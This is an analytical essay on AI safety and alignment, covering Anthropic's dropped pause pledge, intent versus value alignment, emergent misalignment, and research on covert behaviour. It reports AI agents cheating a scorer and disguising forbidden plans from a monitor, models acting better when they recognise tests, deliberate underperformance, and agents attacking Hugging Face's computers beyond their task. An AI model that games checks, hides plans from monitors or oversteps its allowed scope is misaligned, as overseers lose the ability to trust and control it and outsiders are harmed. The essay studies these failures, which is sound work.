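Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set capability levels at which a model would need stronger safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

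In a post on the third version of the policy, Anthropic (2026) says the earlier versions changed its own decisions. To meet the policy's requirements on chemical and biological weapons, it built classifiers, which are programs that check users' messages and the model's answers and block dangerous content. It activated these safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic also reports that its rivals OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version, and that such policies later informed laws in California, New York and the EU.

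If that account is right, a voluntary policy changed decisions at Anthropic and spread to its competitors. But this is Anthropic's assessment of its own policy, and we can't know whether it would have built the classifiers anyway. Anthropic also reports that the safeguards came at a reasonable cost, so they weren't much of a test of what it would do if safety became expensive.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause. It gave several reasons:

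- Capability levels were more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which ruled out a strong claim that the risk was low but didn't show that it was high.
- Governments had moved slowly on AI safety and given priority to competitiveness and growth.
- One company might be unable to provide the safeguards that future models would need. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

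An executive also told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor reported.

The last of the listed reasons is an awkward reason to drop a pause, because the pledge was meant for exactly the case in which the company couldn't provide adequate safeguards. Semafor also quotes a board member who preferred the new flexibility to being tied to the mast. But Ulysses had himself tied there because he knew he would later want to steer towards the Sirens. A safety pledge that a company can drop under competitive pressure gives little protection when that pressure is greatest.

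The argument about competitors is harder to answer. If a careful company pauses alone, less careful ones may build the same dangerous models and take its customers. That is a good reason for a rule that binds every developer, but it doesn't show that pausing alone would be useless, since the company's own model would at least not add to the danger.

Anthropic replaced the pledge with safety goals that it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. In some circumstances, outside experts chosen by Anthropic must review these reports, though none of its models yet required a review when it announced the policy. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further versions of the policy published by 8 July.

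Anthropic supported the Illinois law, and its representatives attended the signing (WTTW, *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks*, 2026). When the audits begin in 2028, an auditor will be able to check whether a developer kept the commitments in its framework, but will not be able to fault the developer for failing to pause if it has already removed its promise to do so.

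## What does alignment research study about a model's goals?

Alignment researchers would focus on the language model behind the pharmacy assistant rather than on the assistant's customers, and ask whether the model's goals match what people want. They disagree about whose wishes should count and what it means for a model to have a goal.

### Intent alignment and value alignment

On the podcast AXRP (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said that an AI system has intent alignment if it is "trying to do what you want it to do". Christiano would still call an assistant aligned if it bought its owner apples because it mistakenly believed he preferred them to oranges, since it was trying to get him what he wanted and better information would correct the mistake. An assistant that knew he preferred oranges but bought apples to earn a commission from the grocer would be misaligned.

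Value alignment is a broader idea. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes its goal as ensuring that powerful AI is properly aligned with human values. Gabriel distinguishes six things a system could align with, and the choice between them can greatly change how the system behaves. Suppose a landlord tells an AI assistant to get the tenant out of flat 4 by Friday.

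| What the assistant aligns with | What it might do |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Set off the fire alarm on Thursday, which does get the tenant out of the flat |
| Expressed intentions | Understand that the landlord wants the tenant gone for good, and have the locks changed |
| Revealed preferences | Notice that he has always backed down when tenants argued, and send a mild letter |
| Informed preferences | Work out that he would go to court if he knew the fine for an illegal eviction |
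| Interests | Advise him to keep a tenant who pays on time |
| Values | Refuse to help evict anyone without proper notice, and explain why |

Intent alignment is closest to the second row. An assistant that has the locks changed for a landlord is trying to do what the landlord wants, but it leaves a tenant homeless. Gabriel objects to aligning AI with intentions alone because they can be irrational, misinformed or unethical.

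A defender of intent alignment could reply that the landlord doesn't want a fine either, so an assistant that was really trying to help would warn him first. That answers the objection for the landlord, but the warning does little for the tenant if the landlord decides to risk the fine. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) points out that alignment research has tended to focus on the wishes of a single human operator, who in this case is the landlord.

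The difficulty with value alignment is deciding which values to use. Gabriel sees the task as finding principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, and doesn't expect researchers to find the one true moral theory and program it into machines. Gabriel also distinguishes a minimalist version of value alignment, which ties AI to some plausible set of values and avoids unsafe outcomes, from a maximalist version, which looks for the best values for a whole society.

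A practical advantage of intent alignment is that engineers can work on it before anyone settles these moral questions. Gabriel doubts that the technical work can be fully separated from the moral work, because the training method may limit which values a system can learn. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. This resembles utilitarianism, the view that people should produce as much happiness as possible. It fits less well with a belief in rights, since a right is supposed to hold even when violating it would increase total happiness.

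### How researchers use the word

"Alignment" has more than these two meanings in published research. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, reviewed work on "sociotechnical alignment", which concerns whether an AI system's behaviour is socially desirable. They searched 37,260 abstracts from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language and computing, for papers from 2022 to 2025. Using keywords, topic software and three human readers, they narrowed these to 281 papers, which fell into seven groups.

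| What the papers treat alignment as | Papers |
|---|---|
| Optimising for people's preferences, usually from ratings of answers | 75 |
| Compatibility with values, morals or cultural norms | 66 |
| Measuring and reducing bias | 45 |
| Safety constraints | 32 |
| Fitting the individual user | 25 |
| Carrying good behaviour over from one language to another | 21 |
| Factual and consistent answers in conversation | 17 |

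The 32 papers on safety constraints mostly concern users who try to trick a model into giving harmful answers. The researchers want the model to keep refusing, and they measure this with collections of harmful prompts and scoring rules. Dönmez and Falenska found that researchers often take these rules from existing datasets without checking whether they suit other groups of people or other uses. A standards committee would recognise the subject but would also expect an estimate of how likely and how severe the harm is, which these papers lack.

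When the review's readers labelled each paper's goal for how a system should behave, the most common label was "underspecified". Two teams could therefore both report better alignment when one had made a model more polite and the other had made it harder to trick. The review covers English-language papers from one archive and excludes alignment papers without a social focus, so its counts don't describe the whole field.

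Some of the confusion follows a social divide between safety and ethics researchers. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers from 12 conferences and found that about 83% of co-authorship links were between two safety researchers or two ethics researchers. According to the paper, safety researchers treat alignment as a problem of control, while ethics researchers treat it as one of justice. Safety researchers would worry that the landlord's assistant might pursue some aim of its own, and ethics researchers would worry that it serves landlords.

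### In what sense a model has a goal

Developers train a language model by choosing how to score its outputs, not by writing a goal into it. A training program then adjusts billions of numbers inside the model so that outputs with a high score, called the reward, become more likely. The model keeps those numbers after training, but its outputs are usually no longer scored.

Training a model to get a high reward doesn't necessarily make high reward its goal. Christiano compares models with people. Evolution favoured humans who had many surviving children, yet few people try to have as many as they can. They want food, sex, company and status, which used to lead to children fairly reliably. A model may likewise learn aims that were correlated with high reward in training without learning to seek the reward itself.

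In practice, saying that a model has a goal is a way to explain and predict its behaviour. A player who assumes that a chess program wants to keep its queen can predict many of its moves, even though the program has no feelings about the queen. The assumption is most useful if the program protects its queen in positions it has never encountered.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, applied this idea to GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download. They told the model to reach a goal square in a maze, one step at a time, and compared its steps with the best possible ones. The model made more mistakes in larger mazes and in mazes with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. We would expect this if the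 model was heading for the goal square and hadn't merely learned to favour certain moves.

The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wasted moves took it towards the key. These moves could reflect a weak second goal of collecting keys, or training on many descriptions of games in which keys matter.

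### Two ways training goes wrong

A model can end up misaligned because its reward fails to express what the developers wanted. In the standard example, from 2016, researchers trained a program to maximise its score in a boat-racing video game called CoastRunners, expecting it to win races. The program instead learned to score highly by going round in circles, without ever finishing the race.

The equivalent for a chatbot is a reward based on users' ratings. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so a model trained on their ratings can learn to flatter. Researchers call this sycophancy. The lonely man's companion chatbot, which agreed that his friends disliked him, is a severe example.

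A model can also learn the wrong goal when the reward is right, if the wrong goal fits the training data as well as the intended one. This is called goal misgeneralisation. In an experiment published in 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained a program to play CoinRun, a game in which the player runs through obstacles to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the program often ran past the coin to the right end. It had learned to go right, which had earned as much reward in training as going for the coin.

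These faults need different remedies. The boat's trainers needed a better reward, such as points for finishing the race, while the coin program's trainers already had a good reward and needed more varied levels. Goal misgeneralisation is harder to notice, because a program with the wrong goal can earn full reward throughout training. Suppose the pharmacy chain rewards its assistant for answers that pharmacists approve, and the approved answers all happen to sound cautious. The assistant might learn to be correct or only to sound cautious, and the chain wouldn't find out which until a customer asked a question whose cautious-sounding answer was wrong.

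### Emergent misalignment

Some models misbehave without any obvious goal. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on new examples. They used 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. As they expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, doing so more than 80% of the time.

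The model had also changed in ways unrelated to programming. The researchers asked it eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It gave harmful or malicious answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans, and others praised Nazi ideology. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

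A model trained on secure code didn't become malicious, and neither did one trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user had asked for it, such as to teach a security class. The flawed code alone therefore can't explain the effect. The researchers suggest that the model picks up the apparent intent behind the answers. A programmer who hides a flaw from someone asking for help is behaving badly, and the model may learn to behave like such a person in general.

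Later work on models' internal activity gives this idea some support. Betley and colleagues cite a study that found a "toxic persona" feature, a pattern of activity that grew stronger when a model was trained on insecure code and then appeared in answers about other subjects.

The finding matters to companies such as the pharmacy chain because fine-tuning on a narrow task is common. Other researchers have produced the same effect with bad medical advice. But a few mistakes in the chain's training examples probably wouldn't cause it. In one follow-up study that Betley and colleagues describe, the effect appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure, and a little further training on good examples reduced it considerably.

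The 20% is the share of answers to eight questions that another AI model judged to be bad. It doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would receive such an answer, and the researchers accept that their tests may not predict a model's ability to do harm in practice. A chatbot can say humans should be enslaved without doing anything to bring that about. The more immediate danger is that it gives violent or illegal advice to someone who asked an innocent question.

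Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as diffuse and "non-goal-directed", which doesn't fit well with definitions of alignment based on goals. Unlike the boat program, which reliably pursued points, the fine-tuned GPT-4o didn't reliably pursue anything, and it usually still refused when users openly asked for help with something harmful. Most people would call it misaligned anyway, which suggests that in practice people use the word to describe a model's general character as well as its aims.

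### Training against covert behaviour

A model that hides what it is doing is a more serious worry, because its developers may not discover the problem from its answers. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published a study of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test. A model might deliberately do badly if it had read that a high score would prevent its release.

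Researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about a written set of rules against deception before acting. In 26 kinds of test that differed from the training material, its rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

The researchers couldn't rule out that some of this improvement came from models recognising the tests. The models' written reasoning showed that they often suspected a test, and in one experimental run the rate of such awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. The researchers also found that this awareness affected behaviour, with models acting covertly less often when they believed their alignment was being tested.

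A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If a model acts covertly in 10% of the tasks it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests, its measured rate is 9.8% when it recognises 2% of the tests. The rate falls to about 7.9% when it recognises 20.6%, although the model is no more honest than before. An increase in recognition of that size would explain only a small part of a fall from 13% to 0.4%. But a model may recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning, in which case the researchers would undercount aware models.

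Both figures are rates of covert behaviour in tests that researchers built to tempt models into it, so 13% probably overstates how often o3 would act covertly in everyday work. The 0.4% could be too low for unsupervised work, where a model has less reason to suspect a test. To estimate harm in use, an assessor would also need to know what the behaviour led to, because secretly skipping a dull formatting rule and secretly disabling a safety check would each count as one covert action.

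### Automated researchers and ten failures

AI systems now do some of this research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to work on ten kinds of misbehaviour, including sycophancy, deception, power seeking and compliance with tricks for bypassing a model's safeguards. For each kind, five agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to improve a small, openly available model. The agents read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, and received a score from a separate program. They could repeat this for up to 48 hours.

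The score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

(new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

If training raised a model's honesty from 40% of cases to 70%, the method closed half of the gap to 100%. The researchers used three to five tests for each failure and combined the results with a geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary average when results are uneven. For example, gains of 0.5 and 0.08 on two tests have an ordinary average of 0.29 but a geometric mean of 0.2. A method that fails to improve the result on one of the tests scores zero overall. The researchers also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

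The leading method for each of the ten failures also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. This matters because an agent could otherwise raise a score without changing much else, an example of Goodhart's law. Most of the gains also appeared in longer simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents had only one test to improve on, the gains did not carry over.

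Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for two and a half years on average. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea for one of seven failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six and a half hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unequal. The people couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it probably included some luck.

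In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on simulated conversations covering all ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5's task was to raise the score on those same conversations, so this result is weaker evidence of a general change than the results from tests the other agents never saw.

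A monitoring program also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a better score by chance, but eight had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the program that reviewed it. Reward hacking, which is this kind of behaviour, was one of the ten failures the agents were supposed to fix. None of the methods the researchers reported came from a cheating attempt.

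All these measurements are of behaviour in tests, and Chen and colleagues describe them as only proxies for misalignment in use. They didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks, which Anthropic also notes in its own summary. The method also needs a known failure and a way to score it, so an agent can't train away a kind of deception that nobody has thought to test for.

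### Whether tests reveal goals at all

Even a perfectly accurate record of what a model did might not reveal its goal, since different goals can lead to the same behavior. Gabriel describes a version of this problem for people. An AI system can't work out what somebody wants just by watching their choices, because many different sets of preferences would explain them. A woman who takes the train every morning may be saving money, or she may hate driving.

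Researchers usually use other knowledge to narrow down the explanations for a behavior. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) makes this point about animals, whose motives are fairly easy to guess because most of what they do concerns feeding, fleeing, fighting or mating. Nobody has a comparable list for language models, and it's often unclear what a model believes. Suppose the pharmacy assistant tells a customer to take methotrexate daily. It could give the same answer because it has the dose wrong and is trying to help, because it has the dose right and is trying to harm her, or because it has no aim beyond producing a likely sentence.

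Arghal and colleagues point out that a model that keeps failing at a task may lack the skill rather than the goal. Mistaking good behavior for good goals is more dangerous. A model with bad goals could behave well in a test because that helps it achieve them later, and the test would then be least informative about the models that are most important to identify.

Models that act as well as talk may provide better evidence of their goals than models that only converse, because researchers can compare their statements with their actions and not just with other statements. For example, a programming agent might report that it fixed a bug when its logs show that it deleted the test that detected the bug.

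Another approach is to look inside the model. Arghal and colleagues trained small programs, called probes, to read the maze model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze, with approximate positions for the model and the goal square, and the model's moves broadly agreed with this map. Such a map can help explain a move that looks foolish, because the move may be sensible given where the model places itself and the goal. But the researchers had told the model its goal and knew what to look for. Detecting a goal that nobody had given the model would be much harder.

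Developers can address many problems without settling what a model's goals are. They can measure and reduce sycophancy, and they can withhold a model that praises Nazis, whether or not it has a plan. But they need to know more about its goals to predict what it will do in situations they haven't tested. If the trainers of the CoinRun program had known that it was heading right rather than toward the coin, they could have predicted what it would do when the coin moved.

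## Is alignment part of safety, a means to it, or something different?

Knowing a model's goals would help its developers predict what it will do, but not whether anyone will get hurt. A system can be dangerous or harmless whether or not it has the goal its operator intends. In the table, "aligned" means the system is trying to do what its operator intends, and "safe" means its risk is no higher than society tolerates.

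| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Aligned** | A program forecasts the weather for airlines. It is sometimes wrong, but pilots check live measurements and train for sudden changes | A face-recognition program accurately picks out members of a minority for a government that persecutes them |
| **Misaligned** | A cleaning robot that earns reward when it sees no mess learns to look away, and the floor stays dirty | AI agents working on a task attack another company's computers, though they have recognised that this is outside their task |

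In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) uses weather forecasts and face recognition to distinguish safety from reliability. A wrong forecast does little harm if people are prepared for errors, while face recognition used maliciously does more harm as it becomes more reliable. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives the example of a robot that avoids seeing the mess.

The attack in the last box was real. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites an investigation by the research organisation METR into the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it".

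Some readers would call the face-recognition program misaligned, since persecution violates any decent set of human values. But *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that an aligned system may still fail to behave as intended because it lacks the ability. A pharmacy assistant that recommends a fatal dose while trying to help is unsafe even if its values are good.

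### Wrong goals as a hazard

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) helped set the early technical agenda for AI safety. It focused on accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that can arise when, for example, developers give a system the wrong objective function (the formula that scores its results). A household robot rewarded only for speed might break a vase on its way across the room. The paper supported work on privacy, security and fairness but treated it as separate. It also noted that people often used "AI safety" to mean reducing the risk of accidents. In that usage, giving a system the right goals looked much the same as making it safe.

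The case for treating alignment as part of safety grows stronger as AI systems become more capable. A shield that covers a mower's blade today will still cover it tomorrow, but an agent with the wrong goal may find a way around its safeguards, and a more capable agent will find more ways. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had recognised a limit on their task and crossed it anyway. A list of that system's hazards that left out the agents' goals would have missed an important reason why the limit failed.

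Alignment doesn't fit entirely inside safety, though. The robot that looks away from the mess is badly misaligned, but a safety engineer would have nothing to fix. The 2016 idea of an accident also doesn't cover every danger. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), which compares three of the original problems with real uses of AI, quotes a definition of an accident in which the results are harmful and unexpected. That definition excludes a government's use of face recognition to persecute people, because the government expects those results.

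*Foundational Challenges* treats alignment as a possible means to safety. It defines a system as aligned if the system is trying to behave as its developer intends, and as safe to the extent that it is unlikely to contribute to unplanned, undesirable harms. A developer can use alignment to make a system safer, but one with bad intentions can also use it to make the system more dangerous, for example by training a model to write fraudulent letters without refusing.

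An honest developer has a similar problem with dishonest users. Großmann cites a mathematical model by Mattsson and colleagues in which an AI can't tell honest users from malicious ones, so any advice that fully helps the honest users also helps the malicious ones.

Alignment seems better described as a means to safety than as part of it, because this allows for cases where alignment contributes nothing to safety or makes things worse. How much safety depends on alignment varies by system. An airline can make up for a poor forecast in several ways, but if an agent can get around its other safeguards, safety may depend on its goals alone.

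### Khlaaf's argument from requirements

Khlaaf argues that value alignment is a kind of system requirement, not a part of safety. Engineers define a system requirement as a statement of what a system must do to satisfy its stakeholders' needs or intentions, and Khlaaf reasons that those needs and intentions are human values. Safety engineers look for the harm a system could do whether or not it meets its requirements.

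In Khlaaf's self-driving car example, the system requirement is to reach the correct lane, and the safety requirement limits how hard a lane change may force others to react. For road users travelling at legal speeds, the limit is 2 metres per second squared, which means slowing by about 7 km/h every second. Suppose the car is about to pull out at 80 km/h in front of a driver doing 100. If she has two seconds to match its speed, she must brake at about 2.8 metres per second squared, so the car has to wait. If she has three seconds, about 1.9 is enough, and the car may go.

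The limit does not depend on where the passengers want to go. An engineer sets it by asking who could get hurt, and can test it on a track without knowing the goal of the car's program. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar division in research on autonomous vehicles. One part of the system plans an aggressive lane change based on what other drivers will probably do, and a separate safety criterion can apply if those drivers do something unexpected.

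Khlaaf's argument is very strong against intent alignment. An assistant that changes the locks for a landlord meets the landlord's requirement, but the requirement itself harms the tenant, so making the assistant more obedient wouldn't help the tenant.

Khlaaf's argument is weaker against value alignment. A car aligned with the values of everyone on the road, not only its passengers, would already avoid making drivers behind it brake hard, so the limit of 2 metres per second squared would be part of its alignment. A defender of value alignment could fairly object that the example contrasts safety with a narrow purpose, getting into the right lane, and not with human values.

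Khlaaf argues that risk assessments and additional oversight are still necessary, however good the system's intent. Complex systems have undiscovered failure modes, and a system can do harm while following a well-meant specification. The lane-change rule, for example, protects only road users travelling at legal speeds, so it doesn't protect a speeding motorcyclist, even though one is foreseeable on a motorway. A car perfectly aligned with that rule would have the same gap, and someone would have to look for hazards to find it.

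Großmann points out that if people work out the intention only after seeing the result, they can call almost any harm "unintended", and nobody can test a claim of alignment in advance. The same problem arises if someone says, after the crash, that the car which hit the motorcyclist was never truly aligned. In Großmann's example, an AI system invents the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. The invention might reasonably have counted as aligned at the time. If Transformers later caused severe harm, people judging only by the outcome could relabel the system as misaligned. Courts avoid this in negligence cases by judging people on what they could have known when they acted.

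Value alignment therefore needs a target that people fix in advance, and any such target will miss some harms. To that extent, Khlaaf is right that alignment can't replace a risk assessment. Even if she is also right that alignment shouldn't count as a subset of safety, training a model to have better goals could still be a safety measure. Brakes are a safety measure, though they can't replace a risk assessment either. If assessors find that a model's goals are a hazard, changing those goals reduces the risk.

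Khlaaf also objects that measures of alignment are subjective at best. But the level of tolerable risk is partly subjective too, since Guide 51 bases it on the values of society.

### Guarantees that don't depend on human values

*Safety without alignment* (Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori, 2023) proposes basing AI safety on an AI's own ability to reason instead of on human values. It argues that alignment has no well-defined target because people disagree about morality, and estimates that harmonising the world's ethical systems would take decades, if not centuries. It also expects an improving AI to get better at escaping constraints that people impose on it, whereas safety based on reasoning should benefit as the AI's ability to reason improves.

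They start from the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that anyone who acts for a purpose needs freedom and well-being to achieve it, and so must claim a right to both. In his view, the only basis for this claim is that she acts for purposes, so she must grant the same right to everyone else who does, or contradict herself. If the argument works, it binds any rational agent, including an AI. In 2019 Fuenmayor and Benzmüller wrote the argument out in formal logic so that a computer program could check it.

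Kornai and colleagues propose combining a learned model with a theorem prover, a program that carries out strict logical deductions. They would run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the theorem prover is the only tool the AI can use. They acknowledge that much of this is still a research plan.

Kornai and colleagues also give an example of why correct answers aren't enough. ChatGPT wrote them a short program to delete every file in one folder that also appears in another. The program did what they asked, but if a user carelessly names the same folder twice, every file matches and the program deletes them all. They conclude that checking for safety means examining situations that haven't happened, which is close to Guide 51's advice on foreseeable misuse.

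In this proposal, a computer can confirm that Gewirth's conclusion follows from his premises, but not that the premises are true or that an AI will act on the conclusion. Kornai and colleagues themselves mention the person who knows she shouldn't eat the cheesecake but eats it anyway. They plan to study by experiment whether the reasoning part of their system should control the rest.

Gewirth's principle would also need interpreting. The landlord could appeal to his freedom and the tenant to her well-being, and deciding between them looks a lot like choosing values. The sandbox is more convincing as a safety measure, but it works by isolating the AI, so it would protect people from a misaligned system too. An AI that can only prove theorems can't sell medicines or drive a car, and giving it those abilities would mean letting it out of the sandbox.

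Another approach, called Guaranteed Safe AI, combines a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks the system against both. Großmann replies that the guarantee is only as good as the specification and the world model. Suppose an AI helps a drug company improve how two proteins bind, which is harmless as far as anyone knows. If a new disease then appears that depends on similar binding, the same help could become dangerous, even though neither the AI nor its instructions have changed.

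### Safety as a property of the whole system

In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz see a "fundamental gap" between value alignment and managing what happens when people use a system. They follow the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who treats safety as an emergent property, one that arises from how the parts of a system interact and cannot be found by examining a single part. Those parts include people and organisations as well as technology, as Dobbe explains in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). An accident can therefore happen even when every component follows its specification, a point that *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) repeats when discussing what AI developers could learn from past disasters.

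Predictive policing shows how this can happen. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime and the police have ten patrols, each of which records ten offences a week wherever it goes. A program starts with six patrols in the north and four in the south, so the police record 60 offences in the north and 40 in the south. The program uses recorded offences as its measure of crime, so it moves a patrol from the south to the north. The next week's figures are 70 and 30. After four such moves, all ten patrols are in the north, and the south appears to have no crime.

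Every record in this invented case is accurate, and the program and the officers do what they are supposed to. Großmann cites research by Ensign and colleagues (2018) that found such runaway loops even when recorded crime matches the real rate wherever the police are. Giving the program the right goals wouldn't obviously help, since somebody would still have to notice that its output determines which data it receives.

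Groups of AI agents may have a similar problem. In a study by Shen and colleagues that Großmann describes, organisations of several agents met business goals better than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. The underlying models had been trained to follow the ethical principles that Anthropic wrote for Claude. Großmann concludes that a group of aligned agents may not be aligned as a group. But he admits that none of the studies he cites established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned, so part of the problem may have come from the agents themselves.

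Dobbe concludes that an AI model can't be safe in isolation and that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms. He criticises the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* for defining an AI system as models plus components such as filters and interfaces, but not users. That definition makes it easy to overlook remedies such as staff training, working procedures and bans.

This makes release decisions hard for developers, who must make them before most of the systems that will use the model exist. Dobbe partly addresses this by setting safety goals for the whole system and then translating them into requirements for each component. A brake pad isn't safe by itself either, but a car maker can specify how much friction it must provide. A model could similarly be required to report its own errors honestly, so some alignment research would still contribute to safety.

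A more serious difficulty is that engineers have to know what the system includes. The agents that attacked Hugging Face acted on computers outside their intended task, so an analysis limited to that task would have excluded them. Dobbe's approach could include those computers, but only if someone had first considered that the agents might act on them.

### Whether tests predict behaviour in use

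Safety engineers who test a product under defined conditions assume that it will behave similarly in use. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) explains why this assumption is hard to justify for AI. Most AI researchers try to show that a system can do something, whereas safety researchers need evidence that it won't do something, including under conditions the evaluation didn't cover. If a model scores 99.9%, the 0.1% of cases it fails are therefore more informative than the score.

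Engineers already deal with part of this problem when they load a lift well beyond its permitted weight before letting people use it. But some language models, unlike lifts, behave better because they are being tested, as OpenAI and Apollo Research found in their study of covert actions. Großmann also cites an experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on texts describing how evaluations work. The models then refused harmful requests more often in safety tests, which suggests that knowing about tests can make a model look safer than it is.

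Testers can lose much of their evidence if a model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose they run 10,000 trials and see no dangerous behaviour. If the model took every trial for real use, they can be 95% confident that it behaves dangerously in fewer than about three in 10,000 real cases of that kind. If it recognised 99% of the trials as tests, only the other 100 are evidence about real use, and the limit rises to about three in 100. If it recognised all of them, the testers have learned nothing about how it behaves when it thinks nobody is checking. The testers may not know how many of the trials the model recognised.

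An operational design domain would define the conditions to test, but it wouldn't stop the model from recognising a test. Engineers can work around this with safeguards that don't rely on the model's cooperation. For example, checking doses against a table of maximums blocks an excessive dose whether the model produces it by mistake or on purpose. This works well when someone can specify the danger precisely, but much less well for an agent that can use a computer in thousands of ways.

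Proving that a model is safe, like testing it, is difficult. Großmann cites proofs that checking even simple properties of common neural networks is so hard in the worst case that no known method is always fast enough for large networks. These results don't rule out proofs about small or restricted systems, but safety engineers working on large general-purpose models have good reason to follow what alignment researchers learn about goals.

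### A field of research and a property of products

*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes two views of which research belongs to the field. Under the Safety Conception, a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from developing and deploying AI systems. Under the Engineering Conception, AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, so a project must also use that discipline's methods, such as identifying hazards, estimating their likelihood and managing the risk.

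The Engineering Conception would exclude several kinds of work that aim to prevent harm:

- theoretical arguments about instrumental convergence, the idea that capable agents with very different goals would all tend to gather resources;
- conceptual work on alignment, such as Gabriel's comparison of the things a system could align with;
- proposals for governing AI, such as requiring a licence to train models that use a large amount of computing power.

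It wouldn't exclude alignment research altogether. Harding and Kirk-Giannini count work on faulty rewards and goal misgeneralisation, including the CoinRun experiment, as identifying and analysing hazards.

They prefer the Safety Conception because it explains what such different projects have in common and would lead funders and governments to judge each project by how much harm it could prevent. They reject limiting the field to catastrophes caused by future systems for the same reasons. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training text, so it makes little sense to assign the two problems to separate fields.

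They want AI companies to stop having separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. The research community is not yet well integrated either. Roytburg and Miller found that 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between safety and ethics researchers.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini also warn that harms from autonomous AI agents have "no analogue" in traditional safety engineering. That may be overstated, since banks have long had to protect themselves against trusted employees with aims of their own, although banks would call this security. Leveson's version of safety engineering is also broader than the Engineering Conception suggests, because it includes management, politics and the law.

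Their argument conflicts with Khlaaf's less than it seems to, because they are defining a field of research and she is defining a property of a product. An essay on why AI systems might seek power can belong to the field of AI safety without being evidence that a hospital's new software is safe. Problems arise when a company presents such research as proof that its product is safe.

### Does loose language lower the standard?

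Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies and safety organisations of "safety revisionism", which means keeping the terms of safety engineering but changing their meanings. A safety case, for example, is traditionally a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a defined environment. The acceptable level of risk has to be set first, because the safety case shows that the system meets it. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, Google DeepMind's safety framework instead uses a safety case to help set that level.

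Khlaaf and Myers West make the same complaint about "red-teaming". In computer security, a red team stages a realistic attack to test whether an organisation can detect and respond to it. In AI, the term has come to mean probing a model for harmful outputs. They also object to claims that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" when nobody has defined a catastrophe or given a probability.

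They fear that the familiar words will mislead buyers, especially in defence. An official who reads that a targeting system has a safety case may assume it has met the usual military standard, and approve a system that would have failed it. Military safety standards can influence civilian ones, so the lower threshold could spread to equipment the public uses.

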